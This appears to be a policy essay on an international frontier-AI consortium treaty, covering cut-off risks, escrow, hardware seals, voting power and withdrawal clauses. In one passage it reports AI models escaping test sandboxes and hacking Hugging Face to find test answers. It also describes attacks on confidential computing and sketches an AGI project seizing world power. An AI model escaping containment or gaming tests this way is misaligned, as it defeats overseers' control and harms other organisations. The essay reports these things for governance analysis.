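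These events are weaker evidence about whether governments would honour an access treaty. The United States had not promised any country these models, so it broke no promise by withdrawing them. The history of nuclear fuel, where suppliers did rewrite their commitments, is a better guide. The suspension was also too short to show what happens to a country whose tax office or air defence has run on a foreign model for ten years.

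A consortium with several members might have handled the June shutdown better. If switching off a model had required a vote, no single government could have done it on a Friday evening on the basis of a report it had not shared. Other members could have asked why weaker models with the same ability were still on sale. But they might also have taken longer to restore the service. Forethought's draft gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes and requires two-thirds to deploy a model. If a suspension also required two-thirds, the United States would need support from other members to order one. It could still block the model's return by itself if restoring a model counted as a new deployment.

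Votes in the consortium would also matter less if its computers and staff were in the United States. The Commerce Department could then impose export controls on them directly by letter, unless American law exempted the consortium, and Congress could repeal that exemption.

Of the conditions that shaped access in 2026, competition may be the least likely to carry over to a monopoly. Both sides wanted a quick settlement in June, and Rozenshtein thinks one of the government's reasons was that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Customers could switch to other models, including Chinese ones, and War on the Rocks, a defence publication, warned that each unpredictable pause would push more of them to switch. If a consortium with a monopoly suspended its best model, customers could not get a comparable one elsewhere, and the consortium could take as long as it liked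 to restore access.

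## Designing supply that is hard to cut off

A supplier that can cut off a service can also charge for keeping it running. In what economists call the hold-up problem, one side comes to depend on a partner it cannot easily replace and then has to accept worse terms. A recipient country would face this problem because it would have built its tax office, hospitals and companies around the consortium's model.

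### Why the threat grows

To keep a service, a government should concede at most roughly what it would lose each day without it, multiplied by the days it needs to find a replacement. Suppose a cut-off in the treaty's first year would cost Chile $10 million a day, and its offices could return to their old software in 30 days. The threat of a cut-off is then worth $300 million. Ten years later, the old software and the people who knew how to use it are gone. The loss would now be $100 million a day and a replacement would take two years, so the threat is worth $73 billion, about a fifth of Chile's annual output.

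Dennis and colleagues describe two routes to coercion. In the first, a country comes to rely on a foreign model and is then told it will lose access unless it adopts certain policies. In the second, which is quicker, powerful countries restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to relax the restriction in return for an agreement that mostly serves them. A development monopoly would make both possible, because the ban on frontier training removes the alternatives before anyone depends on the service.

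Competition limits this kind of pressure today, but the treaty would end competition at the frontier. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that the United States has leverage over its allies only while American models are much better and the terms are credible enough that allies prefer to stay. The treaty would make the gap in model quality permanent by law.

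The supplier could also apply pressure by making the service worse, so the treaty should count a serious fall in quality as an interruption.

### Legal terms

The easiest protection to provide is a closed list of reasons for which the consortium may refuse service. A reasonable list would include only a proven breach of the promise not to build, a dangerous flaw in the model, long non-payment, and a forbidden use such as attacking foreign networks. For a forbidden use, only the offending institution should lose access. Disputes about tariffs, borders or United Nations votes would not be on the list, so the consortium could not lawfully stop supply because of them.

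The consortium should also have to give notice, perhaps 180 days, before cutting off a country's access, unless the reason is a dangerous flaw. That would give the government time to pay a debt or move its most important services to something else.

The most valuable legal term is probably one that requires supply to continue during a dispute. If the consortium can cut off supply before a ruling, a 60-day case in year ten would cost Chile $6 billion even if Chile won, so it may well settle. If supply continues, the consortium has the stronger reason to want a quick decision. A country that had broken its promise would get 60 more days of hosted access, which seems tolerable.

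An independent body then has to decide the dispute. The treaty could set up a standing court of arbitration in which each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. A neutral official would fill any seat still empty after five days, so that neither side could block the case by refusing to name an arbitrator. The arbitrators would have to issue a binding ruling within 30 days.

Legal guarantees are limited because arbitrators cannot run a data centre. Microsoft's promises to Europe are the best existing example of how far legal terms go. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) report in *One year on* that the company's contracts with European governments and the European Commission now bind it to contest in court any government order to suspend its European cloud services. Most customers get less than this, but Microsoft might still lose the case or have to obey the order while waiting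 for a judgment, and a lawsuit did not bring Anthropic's models back in June 2026.

A contract with a company cannot bind the government that has authority over it. For this reason, the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises the white paper by Woodward and Rogoyski, recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other. The treaty could also require each host country to exempt the consortium's data centres from export controls, though the host's legislature could later repeal the exemption. Legal terms are still useful because they make a cut-off slower, more public and more embarrassing, and they work best when the supplier cares about its reputation.

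### A sealed model inside the country

A model that runs in Chile is harder to switch off than one in Virginia. The consortium won't want Chile to copy the weights, so the machine has to prevent even its owner from reading them. Confidential computing is the technology for this. A processor sets aside a protected area, encrypts its memory, and produces a signed report showing which software is running there. The supplier checks the report from a distance, which is known as remote attestation, and sends the key to the weights only if the report is in order.

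In principle, this protects both the user's data and the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat keeping the two secret as parts of the same design, so a Chilean hospital could use the model without revealing patient records to the consortium or giving Chile access to the weights.

Products like this already exist. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Google had made its Gemini models generally available in August 2025 on machines with no outside connection. A smaller version, a single server with eight Nvidia chips, followed in 2026. According to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the server keeps the model's weights only in memory that is erased when it loses power. If someone tampers with the server, it shuts down and marks itself, and the owner has to send it back.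 These details come from the head of the company that sells it.

Another Google product also runs on the customer's premises, on hardware the customer has bought, but it needs a constant connection to Google. According to Google Cloud's documentation, if the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the connection returns. The only model listed for the product is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. For a country worried about being cut off, the product is barely different from hosted access. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, found more generally that products sold as "sovereign" AI often change how a customer depends on the big suppliers without ending that dependence.

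So a treaty that promises "domestic hosting" has promised very little until it also answers some practical questions:

- How long does the machine run without a message from the supplier?
- Can local staff restart it after a power cut? If the weights vanish with the power and only the supplier can reload them, an ordinary blackout could end the service.
- Who replaces a broken chip, and are there spares in the country?
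- Does the software licence expire?

The consortium also has to worry about whether the seals hold. In 2025 researchers published two practical attacks on confidential computing, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use a small device fitted between a server's memory and its circuit board. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces them to a shared weakness: current processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, which gives an attacker patterns to work with. On some processors an attacker can steal the key that signs reports that a machine is intact, and then forge those reports. Fixing the weakness means redesigning the encryption hardware, and Sakurai thinks it unrealistic to wait for that as of 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root secret of one generation of AMD server processors with software alone, without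 physical access.

Sakurai proposes verifying that the machine is in a well-guarded building. The organisation running the building signs a certificate for each processor's unique number, and a customer checks the certificate along with the usual report. In tests, this added about five milliseconds. This is sensible for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company, but it assumes that the building's operator is honest and that attackers are outsiders. In an access bargain, the consortium's main fear is the government that controls the building.

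Somebody other than Chile would therefore have to guard the servers. Chile could provide the land, power and network connection, while a neutral body's inspectors controlled the server room. Chile could still send in soldiers to seize the machines, which are sealed and wipe themselves when disturbed. Its laboratory might or might not extract the weights first. The seals are probably good enough to stop a company that wants to avoid paying for a licence, but nobody should rely on them yet against a government with good engineers and months to prepare. The consortium will probably refuse to send its newest model, and a recipient should expect to negotiate over how old its domestic model may be.

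### Escrow, and what happens to a stored model

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party holds something valuable and hands it over if a stated event occurs. Companies use escrow for software in case its maker goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy is a risk here too because, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, some frontier developers depend on enormous amounts of investors' money.

In April 2025, Microsoft promised something close to escrow for its cloud. According to The Stack, it said it would keep back-up copies of its code in a secure store in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court made it suspend services. The legal right matters as much as the copies, because a partner that ran the code without permission could be sued during a crisis.

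The escrow agent for a frontier model would need the weights, the serving software, the safety filters, chips, and engineers who have run the whole system before. At Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of $3 billion to $5 billion for 100,000 chips, a reserve of 10,000 would cost $300 million to $500 million. The agent could rent these out for weather forecasting or drug research in the meantime, as long as it could clear them within a day. If the consortium stopped supplying Chile without a listed reason, the agent would start the model at its own site and serve Chile from there. Chile would never receive the weights, so the monopoly would survive.

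This reserve applies the idea of a nuclear fuel bank to AI, with the advantage that it is easier to test. Nobody has tested the release procedure of the fuel bank in Kazakhstan. Reactors use up uranium, but running a model leaves it intact, so the agent could serve every recipient country from the reserve for one day each quarter and find problems such as a missing password or a faulty cable before the reserve is needed.

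But a reserve of models works much worse than a reserve of uranium in another way, because a stored model falls behind as soon as a better one appears, while uranium in a sealed cylinder is as useful after ten years as on the day it arrived. Epoch AI's index of AI progress combines many tests into one scale, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5, released in August 2025. The table compares what a reserve of each age would have held with Claude Fable 5, which led the index in June 2026 with 162.5 points.

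| Age of the reserve | Expected gap at 14 points a year | Best model in the reserve | Its score | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 3.9 |
| 6 months | 7 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 7.4 |
| 1 year | 14 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 15.0 |
| 2 years | 28 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 32.5 |

After one year, a reserve is behind by almost twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. After two years, it is behind by about four times that difference. The two-year gap is larger than expected because it includes the jump when the first reasoning models arrived.

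Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In today's market, a reserve more than about four months old would therefore be worth little more than a free model. Under a monopoly, it would keep its value for longer because nobody could lawfully release anything better.

The lag is a little longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that free models trail closed ones by six to seven months. A defender with a stored model would therefore have about half a year before attackers could download one as good. A monopoly would slow attackers who rely on free models, but not a member government's intelligence service.

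A stored model also receives no fixes. The software that serves it will contain flaws, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports signs that AI is now discovering software vulnerabilities at scale. Once somebody publishes a way around the model's safety filters, that method will work on the stored copy until someone updates the filters.

To fix part of this, the treaty should require the consortium to deposit each new model within, say, 30 days of members starting to use it, and each repair on the day of its release. The reserve would then be almost up to date when a cut-off began. After that, the agent's engineers could keep repairing the serving software and could adjust filters without frontier training, but they could not produce the next model.

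A reserve therefore protects a country only for a while. It might run a tax office well enough for two years and a hospital for one. A software company with foreign competitors, or whoever defends the power grid, might be in trouble within months. If the consortium paused development for safety reasons during the dispute, the reserve would hardly fall behind, apart from repairs.

### More sites, and fewer people who can stop them

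Forethought's draft would put half of the consortium's computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. If the American half stopped, the other half could carry the full load only if both had been running at no more than 50 per cent of capacity. With four equal sites in different countries, each could run at 75 per cent and the other three could still cover the loss of one. Recipient countries should ask for a written commitment to spare capacity, because a shortage would affect the lowest-priority customers first.

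Separate operators would also help. If one company runs the service in America and another runs it in Japan, with its own staff and legal right to continue, an order to the first would not stop the second. Both would still depend on the same developer for the next model.

Under Forethought's draft, every founder could also use the shutdown switches, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the encrypted weights. These checks on the United States offer recipients some protection, but every additional switch is another way for them to lose the service. Suppose each of the nine founders independently has a 1 per cent chance in any year of using its switch in a political quarrel. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^9, or about 9 per cent.

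To keep supply dependable, running an approved model should require no further approval, so that a country cannot stop the service by withholding its consent. Releasing a new model should require approval from many key holders, because a bad release may be impossible to undo. Stopping a model should require approval from several, except for a brief emergency stop.

### Making a cut-off expensive

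The consortium could deposit money with a neutral bank, which would pay a recipient automatically for every day of unlawful interruption. Covering the loss in the Chilean example would take $100 million a day, so a deposit of $10 billion would last 100 days.

This would discourage carelessness and petty disputes. It probably wouldn't stop a government that badly wanted something from Chile, because a full year of payments would come to $36.5 billion, under 4 per cent of the $1 trillion annual profit assumed earlier. Recipient countries also share in the profits, so they would be paying part of their own compensation. It would be better to deduct the money from the dividends of the government that caused the interruption.

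A few countries have more leverage over the supplier. Forethought lists refusing to supply chips or lithography machines among the threats that could bring the United States into the project. But the countries it has in mind, such as the Netherlands and Japan, would be founders, and most recipients have nothing comparable. If Chile withheld copper, the consortium would buy it elsewhere at a higher price. Even a Dutch embargo on lithography machines may take years to hurt the consortium, because chips that are already installed would keep working, while a country that loses access to AI would be hurt within a day.

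Small countries would have more leverage if they acted together. If an unlawful cut-off of one recipient allowed all of them to withhold their fees and data licences, cutting off Chile, for example, could put the monopoly in dispute with perhaps 150 countries. They would have to commit to this in the treaty, since each would be tempted to stay out of another country's dispute.

### When the supplier really does need to stop

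All these protections against a political cut-off may also prevent the consortium from withdrawing a dangerous model. A machine with no outside connection cannot receive an order to stop. An escrow agent might switch on a model just after its developer discovers that it helps people build weapons.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt the development and use of dangerous AI on demand. A supply guarantee that nobody could override would be incompatible with that.

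Events in 2026 support both sides. Uppsala University (2026) judged that the reason given for the June suspension was overstated. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their test. Anthropic then searched its records and found three cases in which its models had got out of supposedly sealed tests and into other organisations' systems. These were failures in testing, and customers were not using the models, but a model that serves whole countries would have to be stopped within hours if it failed in a similar way.

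The two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Stopping a safe model for a week costs money and some missed diagnoses. Leaving a very dangerous one running for a week might cost far more. It should therefore be easy to stop a model and hard to keep it stopped. A real flaw is also dangerous wherever people use the model, so a safety stop that applies only to Chile is suspicious. A drafter could turn this into a rule:

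1. Any two of the consortium's safety officers, based in different countries, may suspend a model immediately if they have evidence that it could soon cause serious harm and that a smaller step would not prevent it.
2. The suspension applies to everyone, including members' governments, and to every other model with the same flaw, including unreleased ones. Only the people repairing it may continue to use it. If the danger comes from particular accounts, the officers may suspend those accounts and nothing else.
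3. The consortium moves all users to its best unaffected model the same day.
4. Within 24 hours it gives its evidence to a standing technical panel, half of whose members the recipient countries choose.
5. The suspension ends after seven days unless the panel confirms it. A confirmation lasts up to 14 days, may be renewed, and must state what repair would end it.
6. The model returns to all countries at the same time.
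7. If the consortium keeps a country off after that, the escrow agent starts the reserve and the bank starts paying. The agent may never run a model that is under a valid suspension.

The second clause mentions unreleased models because members might willingly give up a public model for a month if their own officials were already using a better one.

Sealed machines also need rules for who issues their operating permits and how long the permits last. If a machine needs a new permit every 30 minutes, a dangerous model can be stopped quickly, but the supplier can cut off a country's service just as fast. A year-long permit would protect the country from that pressure, but a dangerous model might run for months. The technical panel, rather than the supplier, could issue 30-day permits, and its inspectors at the site could stop the machine by hand within an hour of a valid suspension.

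### A dispute, day by day

The sample below starts with a way around the model's safety filters, a flaw like the one behind the June suspension. In the sample, the United States is also in a dispute with Chile over copper tariffs.

| Day | What happens | What Chile can use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher gets Model 7 to write working attack code. Safety officers in Ottawa and Tokyo suspend it for everyone. | Model 6, by the evening |
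| 1 | The consortium gives the panel its evidence. | Model 6 |
| 3 | Testers try the same trick on Model 6 and on free models. None of them writes code that works, so Model 7 does add to the danger. | Model 6 |
| 7 | The panel confirms the suspension until a new filter passes its tests. | Model 6 |
| 11 | The filter passes and Model 7 returns, except in Chile. Washington says that a Chilean port company works for a hostile intelligence service. | Model 6 |
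| 12 | Chile complains. The panel lets the consortium block the port company and tells it to restore everyone else. | Model 6 |
| 13 | The consortium refuses and withdraws Model 6 as well. The escrow agent starts Model 7, with the new filter, in Switzerland. Daily payments begin, and Chile asks for arbitration. | The reserve, after a few hours |
| 43 | The arbitrators order the consortium to restore the service. | The reserve |

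Until day 11, Chile is only slightly better off than Anthropic's foreign customers were in June, when they also kept the older models and waited eighteen days for the new one. The rule matters more after that. In June, nothing would have prevented Washington from restoring the model to some countries and not to others. If Washington tries to exclude Chile under this rule, Chile loses a few hours of service and the United States loses $100 million a day.

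The panel is the part most likely to fail. Its members may disagree on day 7, and an intelligence agency may refuse to show half of them the evidence. If the model returns when the panel is divided, a truly dangerous one may come back. If the suspension continues instead, any group of members can prolong it by voting no. One compromise is to let a third of the panel extend a suspension once, for seven days, if they believe that many people could die. They could abuse this, but their own governments would lose access to the model too.

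Sometimes there will be no safe model to fall back on, because the older ones have the same flaw. Everyone then loses the service, and no reserve or deposit helps. Hospitals and tax offices need people who can still do the essential work by hand, and a yearly day without AI would show whether they can. Keeping that ability would also reduce the harm from each day without AI, making any threat to cut off a country less effective.

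If the consortium still refuses after day 43, Chile has a working model, a steady income and a favourable ruling that it cannot enforce. If progress continues at the measured rate, its reserve will be about 14 points behind after a year. By then the Swiss government may be under pressure to close the site. Unless the treaty releases Chile from its promise not to build its own model, Chile will still be bound by it.

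## Limiting a monopoly that has no end date

Under a permanent treaty, Chile can bargain only once, before it signs. If the access bargain had an end date, Chile could at least refuse to renew its promise until the consortium restored the service.

### Why the promise weakens

Before the treaty exists, the founders need the signature of every country that could build frontier AI, so they have good reason to offer generous terms. Twenty years later, the consortium may have far more capable AI, while the recipients may have obsolete chips and have lost many of their best engineers to other countries. The founders would then have less reason to keep their promises, and the recipients would be less able to respond if the founders broke them.

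Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes a side that is weak now but will be strong later. To keep the peace, it has to promise its opponent a share of future gains. Once strong, it may want to break that promise, and it will if power shifts far and fast enough. The opponent can foresee this, so it fights while it still has the advantage, even though both sides would prefer a deal that held. Powell's subject is war, but for AI the harmful alternative to a deal might only be a race to build.

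A two-period model adapted from *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows how large the shift has to be. Suppose control of frontier AI is worth 100 in each period, and a group of countries outside the consortium counts second-period gains at 90 per cent of their value. If the group refuses to sign and races, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning control for both periods, and it loses 10 by racing whether or not it wins. Racing is therefore worth 0.7 × (100 + 90) − 10 = 123.

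Suppose the group signs and the consortium hands over everything in the first period, worth 100. In the second period, the consortium offers only what the group could get by racing then. If the group's chance of winning has fallen to 40 per cent by then, signing is worth 100 + 0.9 × (40 − 10) = 127, so the group signs. If it has fallen to 20 per cent, signing is worth only 109, and the group refuses. The consortium cannot improve the first-period offer, because it has already offered everything.

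Permanence makes the problem much worse. If the bargain runs for ever, racing is worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 10 = 690. Suppose the group's chance falls to 66 per cent after the first period and stays there. Signing is then worth 100 + 0.9 × (660 − 10) = 685. Even this small decline is enough for the group to refuse, because one good period cannot make up for slightly worse terms in all the others. The political scientist Tingley found a similar effect in laboratory experiments where paid players divided resources while their bargaining strength changed. The more likely the players were to keep playing, the more wasteful the outcomes were.

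The argument applies to countries that could build frontier AI, alone or together. A country with no prospect of building it has little bargaining power to lose by signing. The consortium may still break its promises to that country, but the country would probably not have done better by refusing to sign.

For countries that could build frontier AI, signing the deal causes much of the shift in power, because a country that gives up frontier training also gives up its best means of enforcing the rest of the deal. Powell shows that the same problem arises whenever two sides bargain over something that affects their future power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938.

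### Sharing power as well as benefits

Chadefaux built his model to show that the side about to gain power can solve the problem by giving some of that power away in advance, so that nobody has to trust its promises. In the model, the two sides never fight if they can bargain over the resources that decide who would win, as well as over the territory itself, however large or fast the shift in power would have been. Governments have made such deals by creating demilitarised zones, scrapping missiles and pooling their coal and steel industries.

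A similar problem arises within countries. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, summarises a theory of revolutions by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, in which the rich cannot credibly promise to share their wealth later, when the poor will be less of a threat. Chadefaux cites their work on one remedy, giving the poor the vote, which leaves them some power after the danger of revolution has passed.

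In an AI treaty, recipient countries should ask for things that will still give them power in twenty years, such as votes, their own research laboratories and keys to the data centres. A share of the profits is useful, but the consortium can stop paying it.

Chadefaux also explains that the solution can fail when the same resource provides both power and benefits, or when third parties are involved. His basic model assumes that weapons are useful only in a fight, but a frontier model is valuable to both a hospital and an army. If the consortium gave up enough capability to reassure recipients, it would have less to sell them. And if China stayed outside, the founders would hesitate to weaken themselves against recipients, because that would also weaken them against China.

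The shift in power may also be smaller than the argument requires. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) calls economic shifts of that size and speed exceedingly rare. AI could be an exception if it greatly speeds up its own development, but nobody knows whether it will. A recipient should still prepare for a large shift, because it would have no second chance under a permanent treaty if one occurred.

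### Which countries can pass or block a decision

Forethought's draft shares some power, but mostly among the founders. Forethought describes its core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and leaving the rest to the United States.

The United States holds 52 per cent of the equity, the other eight founders share 15 per cent, and 10 per cent is for countries in good standing. Later members can buy the remaining 23 per cent. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and all others need a simple majority. The table uses the reading most favourable to recipients, in which their 10 per cent carries votes and countries buy all of the 23 per cent.

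| Coalition | Votes | Ordinary decisions | Major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Can pass | Can block |
| All nine founders | 67% | Can pass | Can pass |
| The eight other founders | 15% | No power | No power |
| Countries in good standing and all later members | 33% | No power | No power |
| The eight other founders and all later members | 38% | No power | Can block |
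| Everyone except the United States | 48% | No power | Can block |

Recipients outside the founding group cannot block any decision, even with the help of every later member, because together they are a third of a percentage point short of a blocking minority. Chile's share would be about 0.04 per cent.

Company purchases could increase the United States' share of the vote further, because companies may buy some of the 23 per cent but may not vote. The draft doesn't specify whether their shares count towards the total. If they don't, and companies buy 22 of the 23 points, the United States has 52 of the 78 remaining votes, which is exactly two-thirds, and could make even major decisions alone. If unsold shares don't count either, it would also have more than two-thirds before any of the 23 per cent was sold.

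In Forethought's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four could block one. This check is missing from the treaty text, so a drafter who copied only the text would leave out the main limit on American power.

The list of major decisions matters as much as the voting rule, because it leaves out the compute threshold, the price of access and the division of scarce computing power. The United States could therefore lower the threshold by itself until it covered the models that Mistral sells today. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so the nine founders could also rewrite the recipients' benefits without any recipient's consent.

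Intelsat, on which Forethought based its plan, began with similar rules. The 1964 terms, reprinted in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the American member 61 per cent of the votes. On the most important matters, it needed another 12.5 points from other members. Its share would fall as countries joined, but a cap on the newcomers' shares kept it just above half.

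The members accepted these terms as temporary and later replaced them. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), no governor on the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. All but three of the governors could pass a decision regardless of their voting share, so the United States needed three allies to be sure of blocking one. An assembly in which every country had one vote decided on amendments. A permanent AI treaty should start from rules like those of 1971, because its members may never get the chance to replace terms like those of 1964.

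Even Intelsat's planned renegotiation was slow. New terms were meant to be in force by January 1970 but took effect only in February 1973, and the old rules continued in the meantime. One of the American negotiators told the COMSAT History Project that agreeing on the new terms took 27 months. Intelsat's members could also threaten to build their own satellites, and some eventually built them. Under a development monopoly, recipients of frontier AI could not threaten to develop their own.

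### Switches and divided weights

Forethought's other safeguards, the founders' shutdown switches and the encrypted model weights, don't depend on votes. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests protecting the weights with a technique called Shamir's Secret Sharing.

Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point. Similarly, six points determine a curve described by a fifth-degree polynomial. The consortium could encrypt the weights, hide the key in such a curve and give each of the nine founders one point on it. Any six founders could then calculate the key, while five would learn nothing about it.

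This protects a stored copy of the weights well. But a data centre has to decrypt them to serve customers, so a government that seized a running data centre might not need the other founders' points. The switches are meant to address this risk. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept them and mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

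Recipients hold neither switches nor points in either version. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a method that a drafter could extend to them. Several countries each send signed messages to the data centres at regular intervals, and the data centres keep running only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries hold keys and the minimum is four messages, the service halts when six or more withhold their messages. A single country in a dispute could not stop the service for everyone, whereas it could if each founder had its own switch.

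Shared keys would give recipients leverage, but only the power to switch off everyone else's service, which wouldn't restore service to a country that had lost it. A host government would also have years to copy the weights to a secret site or work out how to disable the switches. These safeguards may therefore be weakest after a permanent treaty has been in force for many years, when recipients have little else to rely on.

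### How an AI developer could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case of concentrated power. Somebody has to decide what an AGI will do when its instructions conflict or run out, and the paper argues that by default this would be the governing board of the project that built it. If the AGI then improved itself quickly into superintelligence, the board could gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and prevent them from developing their own AI. Nobody could then force the board to give power back, though it could choose to.

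An international consortium is in some ways more likely to end up in this position than a company. A government can take over a company that becomes too powerful. A rival country can threaten a national project with war or withhold chipmaking equipment. But a consortium of allies has greater military strength and fewer potential enemies, and it may contain the whole chip supply chain. Its members can restrain each other, which makes a dictatorship less likely, but outsiders can do much less to restrain the group.

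A legal monopoly would increase the risk that the first AGI project comes to dominate the world. One reason it might not is that competitors would soon catch up, and the treaty would forbid them from doing so.

Forethought treats this as a serious possibility rather than a forecast, and the plan's author now expects a slower acceleration than before. Even so, Forethought concludes that the arrangement should be temporary, because people will be better at designing a government for a world with AGI once they have lived in one and can ask AI for advice. Bostrom, who would leave development to companies with shareholders around the world, also intends his model only for the period before superintelligence. A permanent treaty would settle the question of long-term governance in advance, while both want to leave it open.

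Permanence also makes fixed voting shares riskier. Forethought wants shares fixed so that no country can gain power by rapidly increasing its population, including digital citizens. But it admits that fixed shares could become badly out of proportion. Under a permanent treaty, votes divided to reflect the AI industry of the 2020s might still apply in 2120.

### What happened when the NPT became permanent

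The NPT came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years. Article X then required a conference to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In Article VI, every party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the article sets no deadline and no number of warheads. The coming decision on renewal was therefore one of the few ways that countries without nuclear weapons could press the nuclear powers to act on it.

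In May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. As part of the package, the members agreed on a stronger review process and on goals that included a complete test ban by 1996 and a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. The test-ban treaty exists but is still not in force, and there is no fissile-material treaty. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by well over half since 1995, but New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, has expired.

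This is roughly what the commitment problem would predict, since countries gave up their leverage in return for promises that the nuclear powers kept only in part. It is not proof, because shorter extensions might have achieved no more, given that few countries wanted the treaty to lapse and leave their neighbours free to build bombs. A similar fear could keep countries in an AI treaty even if they were unhappy with what they received.

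Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty kept the right to leave when it was extended indefinitely. Under Article X, a member may withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea is the only country to have used this right. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving. Many members don't accept that it left lawfully, but it tested a bomb in 2006. Leaving was useful to North Korea because it already had a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium. A country without them would have been free to start a weapons programme but would have had little to build on.

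### How other treaties let their members leave

Finke's July 2026 comparison of exit conditions covers eight treaty cases, seven of which appear below. None includes a test for when the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Most of the clauses deal with members that want to leave early.

| Treaty | Duration | Terms for leaving | Who has used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | Two years' notice, no reason needed | Japan |
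| NPT (1968) | 25 years, then indefinite | Three months' notice, extraordinary events | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months' notice, extraordinary events | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months' notice, extraordinary events | Nobody |
| START (1991) | 15 years, renewable for five | Six months' notice, extraordinary events | Nobody |
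| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months' notice, extraordinary events; no exit during an armed conflict | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year's notice after the first three years | United States, twice |

Finke recommends a five-year AI agreement that the parties could extend by two years if they didn't agree on the conditions for relaxing it. A member could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice. This is fairly short, since only about 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

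Finke chose four months because a country that never signed could obtain enough chips to match the leading signatories and start building a data centre, which could take as little as four months. The signatories would need to be out of the treaty in time to stay ahead of it. If no such outsider existed, Finke would not include a right to withdraw, because he thinks the Washington treaty did relatively well without an easy exit, and withdrawals from other treaties have caused disputes.

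The right to leave would therefore protect strong signatories against a newcomer but do little for a recipient whose supply had failed. Such a country might have no frontier chips and few people who had ever trained a large model, and it would need years, not four months, to become a developer again.

### Four ways to make permanence tolerable

A periodic review is the easiest concession for the founders to make, but it protects recipients the least. NPT members can complain at every review conference, but the treaty continues regardless. A review has more force if the founders need recipients' consent to keep something they value. For example, the ban on frontier training could be permanent, while any American vote share above 40 per cent would lapse every ten years unless recipients renewed it.

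The reviewers also need money that the supplier doesn't control. When Intelsat became a private company in 2001, governments kept a small intergovernmental organisation, ITSO, to make sure Intelsat kept meeting its universal service commitments (ITSO, 2025). But ITSO has complained that Intelsat has not given it enough funding in recent years (Warren Communications News, 2025).

A right to withdraw with notice is stronger, provided the country can survive leaving. That right is nearly worthless if a country that leaves Forethought's draft treaty lawfully faces the same trade embargo as one that breaks it. The treaty would have to keep the service running during the notice period and let the country buy chips afterwards. The founders would resist this because they would be equipping a competitor.

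Suspending the ban when supply fails is a narrower remedy, because it depends on what the consortium does. General treaty law offers some support. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a party specially affected by a material breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the state responsible. But it would still owe its promise to every other signatory, and the state responsible might argue that the consortium, not the state, had broken the treaty. An explicit clause would be safer. It could work in stages once arbitrators had confirmed an unlawful cut-off:

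1. After 30 days, the country may buy chips and build a data centre.
2. After 180 days, it may train a model up to the ability of the one it lost.
3. When supply returns, it keeps what it has trained but may not go further.

The third stage limits what a country could gain by provoking a dispute. The suspension still wouldn't be fully reversible, because the country would keep its new model and everything its engineers had learned.

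These rights are of little use to a country that can no longer build frontier models. Preserved research capacity is therefore the most valuable of the four protections, and the hardest for the founders to grant. A group of recipients could keep a shared laboratory with 10,000 chips, train models below the threshold and send staff to work inside the consortium for a few years at a time. At the speeds assumed earlier for an H100, the laboratory would need almost eight years to train a model with 10^27 operations, but if training efficiency improved tenfold a year, after two years it could train an equally capable model in about a month. Inspectors would have to watch the laboratory closely, and its permitted size might have to shrink.

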